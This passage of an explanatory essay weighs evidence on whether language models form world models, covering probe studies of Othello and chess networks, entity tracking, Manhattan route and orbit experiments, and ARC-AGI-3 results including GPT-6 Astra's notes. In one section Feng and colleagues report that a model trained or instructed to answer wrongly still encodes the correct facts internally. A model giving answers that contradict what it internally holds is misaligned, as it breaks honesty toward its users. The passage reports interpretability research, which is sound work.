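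That network's moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time. It scored 64 percent against the weakest level of Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every game had stopped matching any in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying stored games. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents a square held with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent on an untrained network.

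Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41 percent to 92 percent. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves were moves of the removed piece. The edit was cruder than the Othello ones, and it sometimes made the network's representation of other pieces less clear. Still, chess has more kinds of piece and more complicated rules than Othello, so Marcus's statement was out of date when he made it.

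Karvonen's network also helps to explain why a model might play badly in strange positions. Probes of its activations could tell strong players' games from weak players' games. When games began with 20 random moves, the network's score against Stockfish fell from about 70 percent to 17, and the probe classified 99.4 percent of such games as weak play. Karvonen then added a vector for high skill to the activations, and the score rose to 43 percent. Marcus treats poor play away from familiar openings as a sign that the model has lost track of the board, but part of this network's decline plausibly came from predicting the bad moves that players who had blundered for 20 moves would go on to make.

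But Karvonen's network trained only on chess, and on a very large number of games. Li and colleagues had also trained an Othello network on roughly 110,000 games by human players. It predicted illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and even nonlinear probes got at least 9 percent of the board's squares wrong. Karvonen suspected that it had too few games to learn from, and collected about 120 times as many for chess. A chatbot has to learn chess alongside everything else that people write about, and few situations in ordinary text come with millions of exact records. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's network therefore show that next-token training can produce a world model, but not that chatbots reliably learn one or use it when they have it.

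### Right inside, wrong outside

Marcus himself cites *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), a study of the chat model Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers gave the model short passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. One set of probes detected the names and attributes in the model's activations. To find out which names and attributes belonged together, the researchers looked for a shared component that works like a matching tag. "Greg" and "nurse" carry similar tags if Greg is the nurse. When the researchers swapped the two people's tags, the model's answers swapped too.

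They then added an instruction before the passage telling the model to always answer the opposite. The share of the simplest passages for which the model reported every fact correctly fell from 100 percent to 7 percent, but the probes still recovered every fact in 98 percent of them. The team also trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. Its answers about those passages became entirely wrong, while the facts the probes read stayed mostly right.

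So a model can hold the right information and still give a wrong answer, as o3 may have done with the pinned pawn. But this evidence has a clear weakness, because a model told to give opposite answers needs the right answer to follow the instruction, whereas Marcus's examples are mistakes that nobody asked for. The test closest to his examples involved gender stereotypes. The model tended to get a person's gender wrong if the job was unusual for that gender, even when the passage stated the gender. The probes' readings were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so some of the error was already in the model's internal record.

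The facts also came from the passage itself, so the experiment does not show whether a model that calls Harry Shearer British has stored his birthplace correctly somewhere.

Marcus accepts that a model can encode a few simple facts accurately and then report them wrongly. He expects the encoding itself to become unreliable as the facts become more numerous and complex, and suspects that models will also mishandle facts that change. He calls this an intuition. Feng and colleagues did not test it, since the facts in their passages do not change.

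### Boxes that change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using three general-purpose models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B. The models read a passage that lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes. They then have to say what one of the boxes contains.

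The team trained probes on the activations just before the answer to find either a complete record of where every object is or a record of the queried box alone. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the complete record located the objects mentioned in the passage less than 30 percent of the time, against 12 percent by chance. Probes for the queried box were nearly 90 percent accurate, against 50 percent by chance. So the model seems to gather information about one box once the question identifies it, rather than keep a running inventory.

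Removal works particularly badly. The model attaches a tag to the removed object that suppresses its name everywhere, instead of deleting the object from one box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of error, which they then found in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag fixed some of these errors.

This is better evidence for Marcus than any list of chatbot mistakes, because it identifies a faulty mechanism and connects it to the errors. It also fits the tests by Harang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's written record of a chess game deteriorated. The failed search for a complete inventory is less conclusive, because the probes were linear, and linear probes also failed on Othello-GPT until Nanda changed the labels.

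General-purpose models do represent some stable facts about the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to decode the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2 across many different prompts. Their result is hard to reconcile with Marcus's sweeping claim that such models "never induce proper worlds of anything." But his suspicion looks largely right about facts that change while the model is reading, such as the contents of a box, for the models that Tang and colleagues examined. None of them was a reasoning model, which could write out the contents after every step and refer back to them.

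## Do models cope when a route, a physical law or a game is unfamiliar?

A network can predict familiar data almost perfectly even if it has learned a badly wrong picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an example based on Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random moves legally in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Counting legal moves is therefore not enough to test for robustness.

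### Two ways to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues test more than a network's next move. In a city laid out as a grid, going east and then north leads to the same corner as going north and then east, so a network with an accurate map must accept the same onward directions after both routes. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. Going east twice leads to a different corner, and some sequence of directions will be possible from one corner but not the other. The network must accept that sequence only where it is possible, which they call distinction. A test of the next step can miss the difference between the corners, because it may appear only after several more steps.

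They trained three Transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of every step. One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and the third on random walks. All three gave a legal next direction nearly 100 percent of the time, and linear probes could read the current intersection from their activations with at least 91 percent accuracy. The new tests gave very different results. The last three columns of the table show the share of rides that stayed on real streets and reached their destination, for different chances of a detour at each step.

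| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

To create a detour, the team replaced the network's chosen direction with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The shortest-route network's training examples averaged about 38 steps. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step, about 68 percent of rides of that length would have no detour ($0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$). The network completed 69 percent, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most rides with detours fail.

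The team also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever a route fitted them and added a street only when no real one fitted. The maps contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the team put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the networks' errors, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

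The reconstructed map used to illustrate this came from the network trained on random routes, which coped best with detours and still completed 97 percent of its rides when half its steps were open to replacement. A strange map is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will fail in practice. The compression test is also harsh, because a network fails on a pair of routes if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route and not after the other. The distinction test matches the detour results much better.

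The random-route network was much larger than the shortest-route one, but size can't be the main reason it succeeded, because the traffic network was just as large and its performance collapsed. The random-route network was trained on about three times as many examples as the traffic network, and they were far more varied. A network trained only on sensible routes has little chance to learn what to do anywhere else.

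Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random legal moves. The championship network scored 0 percent on compression and the random-move network scored 98 percent. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being swapped for another legal one, the championship network played 5 percent of games without an illegal move, and the random-move network played 97 percent. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that networks learn more from random play because it includes the bad moves that champions avoid. The random-move network was also trained on far more games.

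These results count against the idea that next-token training can never produce a robust world model, since networks of the same design passed or failed depending on their data. But Marcus still has good reason to worry about chatbots. People mostly write about what normally happens, so ordinary text probably resembles championship games more than random ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The team then gave it pairs of clue lists that were worded differently but allowed exactly the same arrangements, and asked whether further clues could be true. GPT-4 answered consistently for only 21 percent of these pairs. Here too, one disagreement over five further clues counted as a failure, so GPT-4 may have been consistent on about 73 percent of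 the individual clues ($0.73^5 \approx 0.21$). That is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements, although all eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained them and could be used to solve problems that Kepler's ellipses could not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a Transformer on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect.

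They then trained it briefly on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to work out the forces. For our own solar system the team supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

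The team used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers on a larger set of simulated systems. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so the network may have had no way to learn the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion depends on both masses. The recovered formula was $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which weakens with distance but is not Newton's law.

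This network predicts the next state very well, so it has a good predictive world model of orbits, but what it learned helped little with a different question about the same planets. It may never have needed to learn about forces, since accurate ellipses are enough to predict an orbit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what next-token training encourages than about what a network could learn.

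In a smaller trial, the team gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets, with the true force at 10 of the 450 points in each. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. All three models can recite Newton's law, so the result resembles Marcus's complaint about models that recite the rules of chess and then break them. But the team labelled the numbers "outcomes" in the prompt and didn't say they were forces, so the models also had to work out which law to apply.

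Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello again, this time with five network designs. After training on 20 million games, all five predicted legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. They also took a network that already predicted moves and trained it further to write out the whole board. Its boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to find the next move.

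In another test, the team gave boards arbitrary labels, trained each network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether different games that led to the same board received the same label. The Transformer trained on Othello did no better than one that had never seen the game. But Othello training did help with the more natural task of learning to say which colour had more discs, raising accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. This suggests that the network had learned something about the board, as do the earlier experiments in which researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board. These networks seem to learn a representation of the board that works for finding legal moves but only partly carries over to other tasks.

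### Games without instructions

All of those networks trained on huge numbers of examples from a single domain. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) uses a set of 135 small computer games to test whether a model can work out the rules of a new game after playing it briefly. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model gains little by trying everything.

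People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recordings of the two models' play. AI coding tools searched the recordings for faults, and people then checked the findings. The most common fault was "true local effect, false world model". In one game, for example, Opus noticed that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy the target pattern.

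Opus also won the first level of another game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus stuck to a version of its theory and never recovered. Like the taxi networks, it had made the right moves despite having a faulty model, and the mistake only mattered when the situation changed. GPT-5.5 tended to suggest many theories without settling on one, and it mistook one of the games for the arcade game Breakout. Marcus's account predicts this kind of error, in which a model treats an unfamiliar game as a familiar one.

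### GPT-6 Astra's notes

Scores rose sharply within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports two scores for OpenAI's new model. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 percent in another harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used the standard harness, so their scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent.

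With its hidden reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, so it can't have succeeded by trying everything.

Astra kept its notes in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. These examples come from two of the games:

| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
| "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" | The level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms |
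| "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" | A plan for changing two coloured mechanisms in order |
| "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" | The positions of the controls |
| "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" | The time, and the player's position, load and direction |

These notes record particular entities and their properties, which Marcus found missing from the DeepMind definition of a world model. In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are close to a literal case of the algorithms and data structures in Wirth's title.

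It's less clear how much Astra's success depends on the notes. The near-perfect score came from runs that preserved its hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't see and which may contain more of the same shorthand or something different. ARC Prize also reports no experiment like the ones on Othello-GPT, in which someone would change an entry in the notes and check whether Astra's actions changed to match.

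*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether language models update their beliefs about a game. It compared people who talked aloud as they played 25 of the games with recorded runs by language models, many of them in harnesses designed to help with memory or model-building. In successful runs, the language models corrected 451 of the 593 false beliefs they had formed about the rules, or 76 percent. People corrected 11 of 15. The rate for language models would probably be lower if it included failed runs. The models still held the other 142 false beliefs in runs that succeeded, so winning a game doesn't require a correct model of all its rules.

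Like Astra, a Claude model described by Liu and colleagues kept precise symbolic records, writing down a patrolling enemy's route as five row numbers. People more often gave a rough description, such as that an enemy follows the player's path.

The games are also much simpler than most real situations. Their goals are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and nothing moves while the player thinks. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it AGI. Practice on similar games may also have helped. The foundation believes that models had already learned its two earlier benchmarks from large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it.

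### Vindication or refutation?

Marcus (2026) published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day the results came out. He calls the system impressive and says it is "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build and use explicit symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He also says that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and calls this "THE key question". He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, but describes his view as very tentative. He cites neither study by Vafa and colleagues, although their detour tests are a good model for the evidence he wants.

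Marcus can fairly claim to have been right about the value of explicit models. Astra did far better than its predecessors on games that require a player to figure out how a small world works, and it kept explicit records of objects, positions and rules as it played. Researchers who expected such records to be unnecessary need to explain this result.

But Marcus also wrote in his 2025 essay that language models "never induce proper worlds of anything", and he proposed combining them with symbolic components. Astra seems to have produced its symbolic models by itself, for games that nobody had explained to it. If it is a language model in the usual sense, his claim about what such models can learn is false, at least for small deterministic games. He could reply that a network that writes symbolic notes and acts on them is a neurosymbolic system. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it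 would also cover any language model that writes out its working, so neurosymbolic AI would no longer be much of an alternative to language models. As Marcus points out, little is public about how Astra works, so OpenAI may have built in a symbolic component.

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks that AI might accomplish by the end of 2027. One task, according to the list reproduced in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, but it uses only turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, a far narrower range than the bet requires.

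Whether Astra's notes count as a world model under Marcus's definition depends mostly on what "internal" means. The notes are persistent and updatable in a way that Othello-GPT's board is not, because a line stays in them until Astra changes it. They last for only one game, but his definition requires only a record of some part of the world. The harness stores them as text outside the network. Stockfish's board, which Marcus accepts as a world model, is also outside its neural network. If that board is internal to Stockfish, then Astra's notes are internal to the system made up of Astra and its harness.

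The more important difference is that conventional code updates Stockfish's record, while Astra has to update its own. It has to decide what to write down, notice when a note has become false and remember to use what it wrote. The Claude model that ran Anthropic's shop failed at this with its discount codes. Astra clearly does much better, but it scored 62.7 percent when it had only its notes to rely on, which suggests that the notes often left out something it needed. Marcus also requires a world model to be trustworthy, and the notes don't yet meet that standard.
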